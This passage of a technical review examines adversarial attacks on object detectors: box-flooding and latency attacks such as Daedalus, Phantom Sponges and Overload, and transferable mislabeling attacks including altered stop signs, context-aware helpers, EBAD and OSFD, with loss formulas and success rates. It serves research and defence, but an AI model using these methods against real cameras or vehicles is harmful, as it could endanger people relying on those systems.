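The area-only loss was the fastest and the most successful. It saves time because it doesn't compare pairs of boxes, and 10,647 boxes can form nearly 57 million pairs. It may succeed more often because moving two boxes apart can push one of them onto a third, while shrinking all the boxes together reduces overlap everywhere except where centers coincide. The success rates aren't strictly comparable, though, since the algorithm measures each loss against its own starting value.

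On YOLOv3, the strongest Daedalus examples raised the false-positive rate, the share of returned boxes that are wrong, to 99.9%. Even the weakest setting gave at least 90%. YOLOv3 returned 812 boxes for 100 clean images and 286,469 for the altered versions, or about 2,865 boxes per image instead of 8.

Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, does not help. After the attack, few boxes overlap enough for their scores to fall much, and the false-positive rate against soft-NMS was 100% at all but the weakest settings. Wang and colleagues also tried discarding every box below a minimum size, which hardly changed the results. The largest printed poster of the attack worked only from 0.2 to 1.8 meters away and within about 20 degrees of straight on.

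### From extra boxes to lost time

NMS compares boxes with one another, so its running time grows faster than the number of boxes it receives. An attacker can use this to delay the detector. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, built an attack for this purpose. It uses one perturbation for every image, so an attacker could add it to a live video stream without computing anything new for each frame. The loss has three parts:

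$$\lambda_1 \, \ell_{\mathrm{max\ objects}} + \lambda_2 \, \ell_{\mathrm{area}} + \lambda_3 \, \ell_{\mathrm{IoU}}$$

The max-objects part raises the confidence of candidates below the threshold until they reach it. The area part shrinks boxes, as in Daedalus. The IoU part keeps the original detections in place so that nobody notices the attack too soon. Shapira and colleagues set $\lambda_3$ to $1 - \lambda_1$, so $\lambda_1 = 1$ turns the IoU part off.

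They trained the perturbation on 1,500 street scenes and tested it on another 500, using YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5. The perturbation budget limits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it isn't comparable to a cap on the change to each pixel.

| Setting | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Real objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
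| Budget 30, $\lambda_1 = 0.6$ | 9,000 | 13.0 ms | 77% |
| Budget 70, $\lambda_1 = 0.8$ | 16,000 | 25.8 ms | 45.3% |
| Budget 70, $\lambda_1 = 1$ | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The attacker has to choose between adding more false boxes and staying inconspicuous. When the loss is designed to preserve detections of real objects, most phantoms appear near the sides of the image, where street scenes have fewer objects. The setting that added 9,000 candidates to street scenes added only 3,000 on Pascal VOC, whose photographs have no such regular layout.

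In a test on traffic videos, the strongest setting increased the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds on an Nvidia Quadro T1000, a laptop graphics card. The frame rate fell from about 40 per second to 16. NMS accounted for the whole increase, going from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds. Random noise with the same budget did not slow the detector and shortened NMS slightly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, argued that an attacker who only wants delay is wasting effort by shrinking boxes. They approximated the running time of NMS as

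$$T = s\left( |C|^2 + |B||C| \right)$$

where $C$ is the set of candidates that enter NMS, $B$ is the set of boxes that leave it, and $s$ depends on the hardware. NMS can't return more boxes than it receives, so the second term is never larger than the first. Saving every box from deletion therefore at most doubles the time, while doubling the number of candidates quadruples it.

The number of boxes that survived NMS had little effect on processing time. With the overlap limit set so that NMS deleted nearly everything, a typical attacked image left 550 boxes and took 200 milliseconds. When NMS deleted nothing, the typical image left 24,381 boxes and took 245 milliseconds. Overload therefore drops the overlap and area terms and only raises confidence, with extra weight on parts of the image that don't yet have many false objects. This also makes it much faster. On the same type of graphics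 card, Daedalus needed about 145 minutes for ten images, while Overload processed 16 images in about 3 minutes.

The delay depends heavily on the hardware. Chen and colleagues measured YOLOv5s's average time per image on four processors when every image was attacked.

| Processor | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| Nvidia A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms |
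| Nvidia A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms |

On the Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras, the attack cut the frame rate from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second. Attacking only a quarter of the images reduced it to 12.3. On a data-center card such as the A100, the detector still handled more than 18 images per second, which may be fast enough for some uses.

Simple limits on NMS have drawbacks. Software that stops after a set time may return nothing for that frame, which is what the attacker wanted. A cap on the number of candidates keeps the delay short but may discard real objects, as Shapira and colleagues and Chen and colleagues point out. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) instead proposes training the detector to withstand latency attacks, and describes this as the first specialized defense for detectors on small devices.

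### Whether a flood reaches an unseen detector

All the delays above come from attacks on a known detector. Chen and colleagues tried Overload images made for one YOLOv5 model on others in the same family and saw no transfer. These models share a design and differ mainly in size, so this is about the easiest test of transfer.

Shapira and colleagues give the most useful numbers, because they counted the candidates that reached NMS on each detector. The table shows those counts for the strongest setting and, in parentheses, the share of real objects the detector still found.

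| Perturbation trained on | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 10 (10%) | 5 (5%) | 19,200 (18%) |
| YOLOv5s and YOLOv4 | 10 (12%) | 10,200 (11.8%) | 14,600 (16.7%) |
| All three | 14,500 (15%) | 11,800 (10.2%) | 13,400 (28.7%) |

For the middle row, a caption in the paper lists the pair as YOLOv4 and YOLOv3, but the appendix text lists YOLOv5s and YOLOv4, which fits the counts much better.

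The flood of boxes appears on every detector used to train the attack and on no other. Adding YOLOv4 to the training did not help the attack transfer to YOLOv3. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know the target's type or version, but their results support this only if the target is in the training ensemble.

The perturbation trained on YOLOv5s alone was meant to add thousands of boxes, but on the unseen detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, it removed boxes instead, and both lost at least 90% of the real objects. Plain noise may be part of the reason, since the random perturbations also shortened NMS time on YOLOv5s, which suggests that they removed candidates too.

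One likely reason the floods didn't transfer is that Phantom Sponges stops raising a candidate's score once it reaches the threshold. Thousands of candidates may then score just above 0.25 on the surrogate, and nearly all of them would fall below the threshold on a model that responds slightly less strongly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Overload can keep raising scores past the threshold and its floods didn't transfer either. Chen and colleagues suspect the feature pyramid, a part of the network that mixes coarse and fine features and may do so differently in each model.

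Wang and colleagues expected the same difficulty with Daedalus, writing that its examples are hard to transfer between detectors with different backbones because the backbones produce very different features. Their solution was to attack several popular detectors at once and hope that the target is one of them. To see how realistic this is, they surveyed 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven models, often with the same downloadable weights.

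Wang and colleagues then made Daedalus examples against YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together, and the examples flooded all three with false boxes. They estimated that such an example could break 54.9% of the surveyed projects, the share that used one of those models. But the attack used the gradients of all three detectors, so the result doesn't show whether the examples would work on unseen ones. The estimate also assumes that those projects never retrained their models. In their conclusion, they list attacks without any knowledge of the target as an unsolved problem.

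### A weak effect on almost every detector

The February 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They trained Phantom Sponges on YOLOv3, and it did some damage to all seven detectors they tested. The drops below are relative to each detector's clean score. The last column covers the share of real objects that the detector finds and names correctly.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Fall in mAP | Fall in objects correctly found and named |
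|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 75.8 | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 17.2% | 10.0% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 10.9% | not usable |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 19.1% | 11.1% |
| DINO | 89.6 | 2.3% | 0.9% |

FCOS and YOLOX are one-stage convolutional detectors. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN and here has a transformer backbone, and DINO is a newer, stronger variant of DETR. One cell is unusable because the published row for Mask R-CNN is an exact copy of the row for FCOS.

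An attack normally hurts its surrogate most, but here four unseen detectors lost more than the surrogate, YOLOv3. One of the four was DETR, which has no NMS to overload. This looks more like general damage to the image than a successful flood, and the perturbation is large enough to make that plausible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 70 spread over a 640 by 640 color image is an average change of about 16 brightness levels out of 255, twice the usual per-pixel cap.

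The last column also supports this. A phantom on an empty patch of road can't reduce the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly, so the detectors must have missed or mislabeled some real objects. Winter and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the attack being designed to preserve the original detections. But they ran it with $\lambda_1 = 1$, which turns preservation off, and in the original study YOLOv5s kept only 18% of its real objects at that setting.

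Phantom Sponges may have been weaker in the benchmark, even on YOLOv3. Such attacks can lose much of their effect on another implementation of the same detector. In the same benchmark, TOG's fabrication attack cut one implementation of YOLOv3 from 78.72 mAP to 37.09, but the same images cut another only from 75.84 to 68.15. If the Phantom Sponges images were also made on one implementation and tested on another, even the YOLOv3 row measures transfer.

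A small drop in mAP doesn't rule out a flood, though, because phantoms that barely pass the threshold rank below most real detections. Distinguishing a flood from noise would require counting the boxes on each detector and comparing that count with the one random noise of the same size produces. Without such counts, noise is the more likely explanation, because Shapira and colleagues counted candidates on unseen detectors and found no flood.

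### Detectors without NMS

Flooding also requires a detector that can return a very large number of boxes. The original DETR always makes 100 predictions. An attacker with full access can turn "no object" predictions into phantoms, as Yahn and colleagues did, but the output cannot exceed 100 boxes, and the detector does the same amount of computation whether the boxes are real or not. Chen and colleagues therefore say that Overload does not apply directly to DETR or to CenterNet, another detector without NMS.

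Even among detectors that use NMS, some are less exposed than others. YOLOv8 produces 8,400 candidates for an image on which YOLOv5 produces 25,200. Overload pushed a typical image to 8,313 candidates on YOLOv8, almost the maximum, but if NMS time grows with the square of the number of candidates, NMS takes about a ninth as long for a full flood on YOLOv8 as on YOLOv5. SSD is harder to flood because its class probabilities must sum to 1, so one box can't count as several objects at once. Overload produced only about 300 to 1,000 candidates on it.

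Extra boxes can still slow down software that uses the detector's output. Chen and colleagues give the example of a collision-avoidance system that predicts a path for every object it receives. If DETR were the detector, that system would have at most 100 paths to predict instead of thousands.

An attacker could also try to slow the network itself. Sponge examples do this by making more of a network's internal values nonzero, which takes more time and energy on hardware that skips multiplications by zero. Shapira and colleagues tried this on YOLO before turning to NMS, but it failed because most of the values were already nonzero on ordinary images.

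## The case that a chosen wrong label can be made to transfer

The best evidence that a chosen wrong label can transfer comes from a group at the University of California, Riverside. On Pascal VOC, with a perturbation budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the group's better attacks put the chosen label on the chosen object in roughly 25% to 30% of attempts without any feedback from the target. The rate rises above 50% with a few rounds of feedback.

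Chance explains little of this. Pascal VOC has 20 classes, so an attack that gave every object a random wrong label would assign the chosen label only about 5% of the time.

### Early attempts

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced DAG, short for Dense Adversary Generation. It attacks the region proposals of Faster R-CNN. Each proposal $t_n$ has a true label $l_n$, and the attack assigns it a wrong one, $l'_n$. The loss adds up the difference between the two scores over all proposals:

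$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \right]$$

Lowering $L$ reduces the score of each true label and raises the score of its replacement. Xie and colleagues picked the replacements by shuffling the list of classes for each image, so every dog in a picture might get the target label "train".

Changing the image also changes which proposals the network makes, and the network may classify the new ones correctly. DAG therefore attacks far more proposals than the detector normally uses. Xie and colleagues raised the overlap limit for proposal NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Any new proposal is then likely to lie within a few pixels of one already under attack.

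DAG is only loosely targeted, though. It stops working on a proposal as soon as the true label loses the top score, even if the new top label isn't the chosen one. It also transferred poorly between network designs. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with a ZFNet backbone cut the mAP of the same design, trained on more data, from 61.07 to 22.15, but cut that of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone only from 69.14 to 66.01. Adding the perturbations from a ZFNet model and a VGG model worked better, lowering the mAP of one version of R-FCN from 76.40 to 63.93. However, mAP doesn't measure whether any object got its planned label.

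In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tried to produce a chosen label with a printed object. They altered the red part of a stop sign so that Faster R-CNN would detect it as a person or a sports ball, and left the white lettering alone so that people could still read the sign. The optimization pushed every region proposal toward the chosen label while randomly varying the sign's background, position, size and rotation.

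The detector used to design the signs gave "person" as its top label for the first sign in 87% of 15 indoor photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. For the second sign, its top label was "sports ball" in 40%. In video from a moving car, it reported the first sign as a person in 190 of 405 frames and reported nothing there in 214.

Chen and colleagues then ran the same photographs through seven other detectors, for 105 tests per sign. The "person" sign kept the detector from reporting a stop sign in 45 tests, the "sports ball" sign in 30, and a third sign, designed to cause any error at all, in only 3. However, the researchers counted only whether the detector still found a stop sign. In the 45 tests where the "person" sign worked, the detector could have reported a person, reported some other object or missed the sign entirely, so ShapeShifter doesn't establish that a chosen label transfers.

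### Changing the neighbors too

A detector's decision about one object depends partly on the rest of the image. A table is more plausible beside a chair than beside a bird, so a false "table" label might hold better if the attacker also relabels a neighboring bird as a chair. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) based an attack on this idea in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*. In their terms, the victim object is the one whose label the attacker wants to change, and helper objects are neighbors that the attack relabels, or phantoms that it adds, to make the false label fit the scene.

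The attack chooses helpers using three graphs, which Cai and colleagues computed from ordinary labeled photographs. Each graph has one node per class and a link between every pair of classes.

- The co-occurrence graph records how often classes appear together. Its link from class $i$ to class $j$ holds $p(c_j \mid c_i)$, the share of class $i$'s companions that belong to class $j$. The link from "table" to "chair" is 0.46.
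- The distance graph records how far apart the centers of two objects usually are, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.
- The size graph records the usual height and width of one object when the other is present, again relative to the diagonal.

In the paper's main example, a picture contains two birds, and the attacker wants the detector to call the lower one a table. The attack runs as follows:

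1. Compute a perturbation that changes only the lower bird to "table", and try the image on the target detector.
2. If that fails, compute a new perturbation that also changes the upper bird to "chair", and try again.
3. If that fails too, add a phantom chair near the table, using the average distance and size from the graphs, and try again.

The attack can use up to five helpers, so it makes at most six tries. It draws each helper's label at random from the co-occurrence probabilities, so objects that commonly co-occur, such as chairs, come up often. It computes each perturbation with TOG's mislabeling method, using the planned labels as the desired output and reducing the combined loss of two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

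Cai and colleagues tested the attack on 500 Pascal VOC images and 500 COCO images, each with two to six objects. The chosen label was a random class absent from the original image. An attack succeeded if the detector put a box with that label on the victim object, with an IoU above 0.3. This rule is lenient because an attack counts as a success even if a second box on the same object keeps the original label.

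They also ran two controls. The baseline changes only the victim object. The random-helper control adds helpers but picks their labels and positions at random. Each cell below gives the success rates on Pascal VOC, in percent, for the baseline, random helpers and context-based helpers, in that order.

| Target detector | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 13.8 / 19.4 / 22.6 | 24.0 / 31.0 / 35.2 | 29.8 / 37.8 / 42.0 |
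| Libra R-CNN | 9.2 / 17.4 / 20.4 | 21.4 / 29.6 / 38.4 | 28.6 / 36.8 / 44.2 |
| FoveaBox | 22.2 / 31.6 / 33.6 | 34.4 / 46.2 / 51.6 | 41.6 / 53.4 / 56.8 |
| FreeAnchor | 27.4 / 37.8 / 39.2 | 41.8 / 54.4 / 56.6 | 48.0 / 59.8 / 63.6 |
| DETR | 9.6 / 17.4 / 20.2 | 14.4 / 28.0 / 34.0 | 20.4 / 34.4 / 40.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 23.2 / 36.8 / 39.2 | 37.6 / 52.6 / 58.4 | 38.6 / 52.8 / 59.0 |

The full attack reached 55.8% and 75.6% on the two surrogates at a budget of 10, so it often failed even with full access. COCO was harder, perhaps because it has more classes. The average over the six unseen detectors on COCO was 17.6% at a budget of 10 and 34.9% at 30, compared with 10.5% and 21.8% for the baseline.

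Cai and colleagues claim an average gain over the baseline of more than 10 percentage points, and up to 20 on some detectors. Over both datasets, all three budgets and all six unseen detectors, the average gain is 12.8 points, from 22.0% for the baseline to 34.8% for the full attack. But random helpers average 31.0%, so about 9 of those points don't depend on the helpers making sense.

The remaining 3.8 points are the best estimate of what context adds. The effect is small but consistent: sensible helpers beat random ones in 34 of the 36 comparisons. The attacker also doesn't need the target's training data to choose sensible helpers. Cai and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 between the co-occurrence figures for Pascal VOC and COCO.

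Random helpers may do so well because they allow extra tries. The baseline has only one plan, while the attacks with helpers can test up to six images on the target and stop at the first success. Each image is still a transfer attack, since the target's outputs aren't used to compute any perturbation, but the success rate is the chance that at least one of up to six images works. An attacker who owns a copy of the target system can retry this way, but one who gets a single chance at a passing car can't.

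### The same idea with a single try

In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) removed the attacker's retries. The attacker submits one image and gets no response before or after. They also added a context check to the target, which rejects any list of detections containing two classes that never appear together in the training data. The attack has to produce the chosen label and pass this check.

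The attacker has only one try and so needs to pick a good plan in advance. Cai and colleagues therefore measured how often they could turn each class into each other class on the surrogate, and recorded the results in a "perturbation success probability matrix". For every object besides the victim, the attack uses the label that co-occurs with the chosen one and is easiest to produce from that object. For example, if the attacker wants a crosswalk to become a boat, a nearby stop sign might have to become water, since boats and stop signs rarely appear in the same picture.

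The table shows success rates in percent on Pascal VOC at a budget of 10, with Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate. The last row shows a version of the earlier attack with retries, under the same context check.

| Labels for the other objects | Tries | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 20.2 |
| Random choice among co-occurring labels | 1 | 21.0 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
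| Easiest co-occurring labels | 1 | 23.2 | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Co-occurring labels, one helper at a time | Up to 6 | 35.8 | 40.2 | 46.2 |

The attack with retries starts by changing only the victim object, as in the second row. From the second row to the last, the average rises from 16% to 41% with up to five more tries, each with a new helper. This supports the suspicion that retries accounted for much of the gain in the first study, although neither study separates the effect of retries from that of new helpers.

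A single well-chosen try still succeeds 26% of the time on average, and 53% at a budget of 30. On COCO, the averages are 19% and 36%. The attack relies purely on transfer, and the context check makes this test stricter than the earlier one.

The check complicates the comparison with random labels, though. Even on the surrogate, with a large budget of 50, random labels succeeded only 34% of the time, while co-occurring labels succeeded 90% of the time. The attacker has full access to the surrogate in both cases, so the check probably rejected many of the random lists. Co-occurring labels may therefore do better largely because they pass the check, rather than because they make the detector more likely to output the false label.

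The tests also favor the attacker because the surrogate and target detectors shared their training data and list of classes. All the detectors came from MMDetection, a software library, with weights trained on the same COCO images. Cai and colleagues leave testing with different training data or classes to future work.

### Balancing the surrogates

Another way to improve transfer is to attack an ensemble of surrogates. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) found that the usual method, adding the surrogates' losses together, is flawed because the losses of different detectors vary greatly in size. For targeted attacks, the loss of YOLOv3 is nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, so an attack on the sum optimizes almost entirely against YOLOv3. With equal weights and a budget of 10, the attack fooled YOLOv3 91.5% of the time and Faster R-CNN only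 27.9% of the time.

Their method, EBAD, gives each surrogate $i$ a weight that cancels out the size of its loss:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N L_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is surrogate $i$'s loss for the desired output, and $N$ is the number of surrogates. If there are two surrogates with losses of 60 and 1, their weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each contributes 30.5 to the total. This step uses no information from the target model.

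In EBAD's optional second step, the attacker tries an image on the target, slightly raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, computes a new image and keeps the weight that gives the lowest loss on the target. The main experiments allow five queries to the target. The table shows success rates in percent on Pascal VOC at a budget of 10, under the same IoU rule as the first context study and without a context check.

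| Attack | Feedback from the target | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two surrogates, equal weights | None | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| Two surrogates, balanced | None | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| Faster R-CNN alone | None | 31.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 10.6 |
| Two surrogates, balanced and tuned | Loss, 5 queries | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |
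| Five surrogates, balanced and tuned | Loss, 5 queries | 68.9 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 53.2 |

Balancing raises the average success rate of the two-surrogate attack from 9.8% to 27.9% without any feedback. The first context attack did about as well, averaging 27.2% on the same five detectors with up to six tries.

But Faster R-CNN alone does just as well, at 28.7%. With one surrogate there are no weights to tune, so this result is also pure transfer. Balancing therefore seems mainly to undo the harm that YOLOv3's large loss did to the attack, and adding YOLOv3 as a second surrogate brought no clear benefit. The single-surrogate result also weakens one of the paper's starting points, that targeted attacks from a single surrogate rarely succeed, because the success rate was about 30% on four of the five detectors, and 40% on one of those.

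The highest rates depend on the second step, tuning the weights, which raises the average from 27.9% to 48.7%. With five surrogates and tuning, the rate reaches 67.7%. To tune the weights, the attacker needs the target's loss for the desired output, which is much more informative than knowing whether an image worked. A camera that returns only boxes, labels and scores doesn't provide that loss directly. Cai and colleagues therefore describe their method as a combination of transfer and queries.

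Without tuning, the balanced attack averaged 16.0% on COCO at a budget of 10 and 31.4% at 30. With tuning, it averaged 30.6% and 57.6%. Even the attacks without feedback used a little information from the target, because Cai and colleagues picked the victim object from the target's detections on the clean image. A real attacker without those detections could usually guess that a detector will find a clearly visible car.

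DETR was the hardest of these targets, which is consistent with Jayasundara and colleagues' report that attacks designed for convolutional detectors are much less effective on transformers. Yet in the first context study, Deformable DETR was one of the easiest detectors to fool, so using a transformer doesn't by itself protect a detector from a chosen label. The choice of surrogates may matter more. When Cai and colleagues replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR in the surrogate pair, the balanced attack without feedback reached 26.5% on DETR at a budget of 20, compared with 21.6% for the original pair.

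### Copying the layout of a real scene

Co-occurrence is a crude measure of whether a scene makes sense, because a scene can pass with a traffic light at the bottom of the picture or ten beds in one room. *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that also accounts for the overall layout.

GLOW searches the COCO training set for photographs that contain the chosen label in about the same place as the victim object. It then pairs the other boxes in each photograph with the remaining objects in the attacked image by position and size, and takes the labels for the whole scene from the photograph whose boxes match best. For example, if a real photograph has a monitor above a keyboard and a mouse, the attack can give those labels to three objects in a similar arrangement.

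Bao and colleagues gave the attacker no feedback. They also varied how much the chosen label differed in meaning from the objects already in the scene, measured by the distance between the words in a language model's representation. "Far" labels are among the most different and "near" labels among the most similar. The budget was 30, and the target was DETR for COCO and RetinaNet for Pascal VOC. An attack again had to pass a co-occurrence check. The table gives success rates in percent.

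| Labels for the other objects | COCO, far | COCO, middle | COCO, near | VOC, far | VOC, middle | VOC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 | 16 | 23 | 13 | 19 | 27 |
| Random | 12 | 21 | 27 | 10 | 17 | 26 |
| Context-aware plan | 18 | 29 | 34 | 8 | 19 | 30 |
| The chosen label for every object | 21 | 34 | 38 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| GLOW | 21 | 30 | 35 | 11 | 22 | 33 |

With the other objects unchanged, a near label transferred to DETR almost three times as often as a far one. An attacker who only needs a truck to be detected as a bus, for example, therefore has better odds than one who needs it to be detected as a banana.

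Without retries, the context-aware plan still gained 10 to 13 points over the unchanged scene on COCO. On Pascal VOC, it lost 5 points for far labels and gained only 3 for near ones. Even the COCO gain may overstate how much context helps the label itself, because the co-occurrence check can reject an unchanged scene for containing the new label.

The fourth row is harder to reconcile with the context argument. Giving every object the chosen label matched or beat GLOW on COCO and came within 2 points of it on Pascal VOC. This attack passes the co-occurrence check easily, because objects of most classes appear alongside others of the same class, but a scene in which every object is a sofa isn't realistic. Perhaps the attack benefits when changes to neighboring objects all push in the same direction, whether or not the result is plausible.

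GLOW has a clearer advantage when the whole scene must look plausible. Bao and colleagues also required the detected boxes and labels to resemble the layout of a real training image. Under this requirement, GLOW succeeded 5%, 12% and 18% of the time on Pascal VOC for far, middle and near labels, and no other method beat it at any distance. On COCO, it succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time, and other methods sometimes tied with it.

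Another test required the attack to produce exactly two objects with the chosen label, in plausible positions. GLOW succeeded about half the time against the surrogate on COCO. On unseen detectors, its success rate never exceeded 4% on either dataset, even though a single false label can transfer fairly often.

### Detectors that take their labels as text

Open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO and GLIP, don't have a fixed list of classes. The user types the names of the things to look for, and the detector matches them to regions of the image. This further limits the attacker, because a chosen label can appear only if the user asked for it or something close to it.

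*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) gives some indirect evidence. It tests EBAD images on 26 detectors that were not used to make them, and describes GLIP and DETR as relatively robust. But it reports only falls in mAP, not how often the chosen label appeared.

An attacker can reliably get a chosen label from such a detector by tampering with it in advance. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), a user with a few hundred labeled images pays someone else to adapt Grounding DINO to them. The contractor secretly trains the detector to give a label of the contractor's choice to any object that carries a small visual trigger. This is a serious risk for anyone who outsources training, but it isn't transfer, because the attacker has full access to the model the victim will use.

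Neither result changes the estimate from the older detectors. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that transfer attacks on tasks with structured outputs, such as detection, have received little attention compared with attacks on image classifiers.

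## The case that damage transfers but the attacker's goal does not

An attack that fails to produce its chosen label on an unseen detector may still do damage. The detector may miss the object, give it a different wrong label or report extra objects around it. Some of the evidence on transfer therefore fits the view that an attacker can often harm an unseen detector but can't reliably choose how it fails.

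Many detectors use the same few backbone designs, but the later layers, which turn the backbone's features into boxes, scores and labels, vary much more. A perturbation that ruins a person's features on one detector may therefore ruin them on several, but the resulting error depends on each detector's later layers. Suppose the damage lowers the "person" score from 0.81 to 0.30 on two detectors with a threshold of 0.5. On the first, no other class reaches the threshold, so the person disappears. On the second, the damaged features resemble a dog's enough for "dog" to score 0.60, so the detector labels the person a dog.

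### One picture, four detectors

Chow and colleagues gave an early example in their two TOG papers. They computed each attack on SSD300 using a photograph of a person riding a bicycle, then ran the altered images on three other detectors. The table combines what the two papers report.

| Detector | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabeling, least-likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 (surrogate) | No objects | Many false objects | Person and bicycle both become "bus" |
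| SSD512 | No objects | Many false objects, but fewer | False objects |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1) | Errors of another kind | False objects | Errors of another kind |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | No transfer | No transfer | Accounts conflict |

SSD512 has the same design and backbone as SSD300 and differs mainly in input resolution. The vanishing attack transferred to it intact, but the attack meant to produce two buses created phantom objects instead. The most-likely version of the mislabeling attack, which had made SSD300 label the pair as a dog on a horse, did not transfer at all.

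On the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, fabrication kept its intended effect and vanishing did not, the opposite of what one would expect from the case for erasure. The fabrication result comes from the July paper, where the attack only raises objectness. The April paper describes least-likely mislabeling on the Darknet53 version as a success in one sentence and as a failure a few lines later.

Chow and colleagues also tried a universal perturbation, a single pattern trained on 12,800 images to make objects in any picture go undetected. It made both SSD models return no detections. It also caused errors in both YOLOv3 models, but they returned wrong or extra boxes or wrong labels rather than nothing.

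All of this evidence comes from one image, which appears in both papers. It proves that an attack can have different effects on different detectors, but not how often that happens or which goal transfers best. The transfer scores in the July paper cover only random-output attacks.

The result can also vary from picture to picture on a single detector. When Chow and colleagues ran TOG's random-output attack on Faster R-CNN, the detector reported many false objects in three of their four example pictures and nothing in the fourth, which showed two cats.

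### From outputs to features

If the backbone is what detectors have in common, an attacker might do better to damage its features directly. UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary), which Wei and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attack of this kind. It trains a generator, a network that produces the altered image in a single pass. Part of the training loss comes from DAG, the earlier attack that relabels Faster R-CNN's region proposals. The other part pushes the backbone's features toward a fixed random pattern, using the region proposals to determine which areas matter most.

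Chow and colleagues computed UEA and two other random-output attacks on Faster R-CNN and tested the resulting images on four other detectors. They report mAP on Pascal VOC.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1) | SSD300 | SSD512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 |
| TOG, random-output | 2.64 | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 |
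| DAG | 3.56 | 81.21 | 70.37 | 75.15 | 78.38 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 51.92 | 31.88 | 47.08 | 47.66 |

UEA did the least damage to the surrogate and by far the most to the other detectors. A shared backbone doesn't explain this well. Faster R-CNN and the two SSD models all use VGG16. The YOLOv3 models use other backbones, yet UEA lowered their scores by 38% and 56%, compared with 38% and 40% for the SSD models.

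A simpler explanation is that UEA changes the image much more. Its largest pixel change was 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eleven times TOG's limit, and Chow and colleagues suggest that this is why it transferred better. Results that Yahn and colleagues collected from earlier work support this explanation. UEA had no advantage over DAG on two detectors when both attacks had the same perturbation budget of 0.063. UEA left DETR at 28.5 mAP and DAG left it at 28.6, while both left a detector with a Swin backbone, a widely used transformer design, at 50.7.

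### How OSFD damages features

OSFD, from 2024, transfers much better with far smaller pixel changes. Ding, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*. It relies on the fact that a backbone's features are usually large where there is an object, smaller around the object's edges and close to zero elsewhere. The attack weakens the large features and strengthens the ones around them by making this loss as large as possible:

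$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \left( F_{ij}(T(\tilde{x})) - k \, F_{ij}(x) \right)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one. The backbone has $n$ stages, and $F_{ij}$ is value $j$ of the $N_i$ values in stage $i$. $T$ slightly rotates, resizes and blurs the altered image, with new random settings at each step. Ding and colleagues set the constant $k$ to 3.

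Some invented numbers show why this has opposite effects on and beside an object. Suppose a feature on the object has the value 2 in the original image. The loss compares its value in the altered image with 3 times that, or 6. The altered value starts near 2, so the squared difference starts near 16. Lowering the value to 1 increases the squared difference to 25, so the attack weakens the feature.

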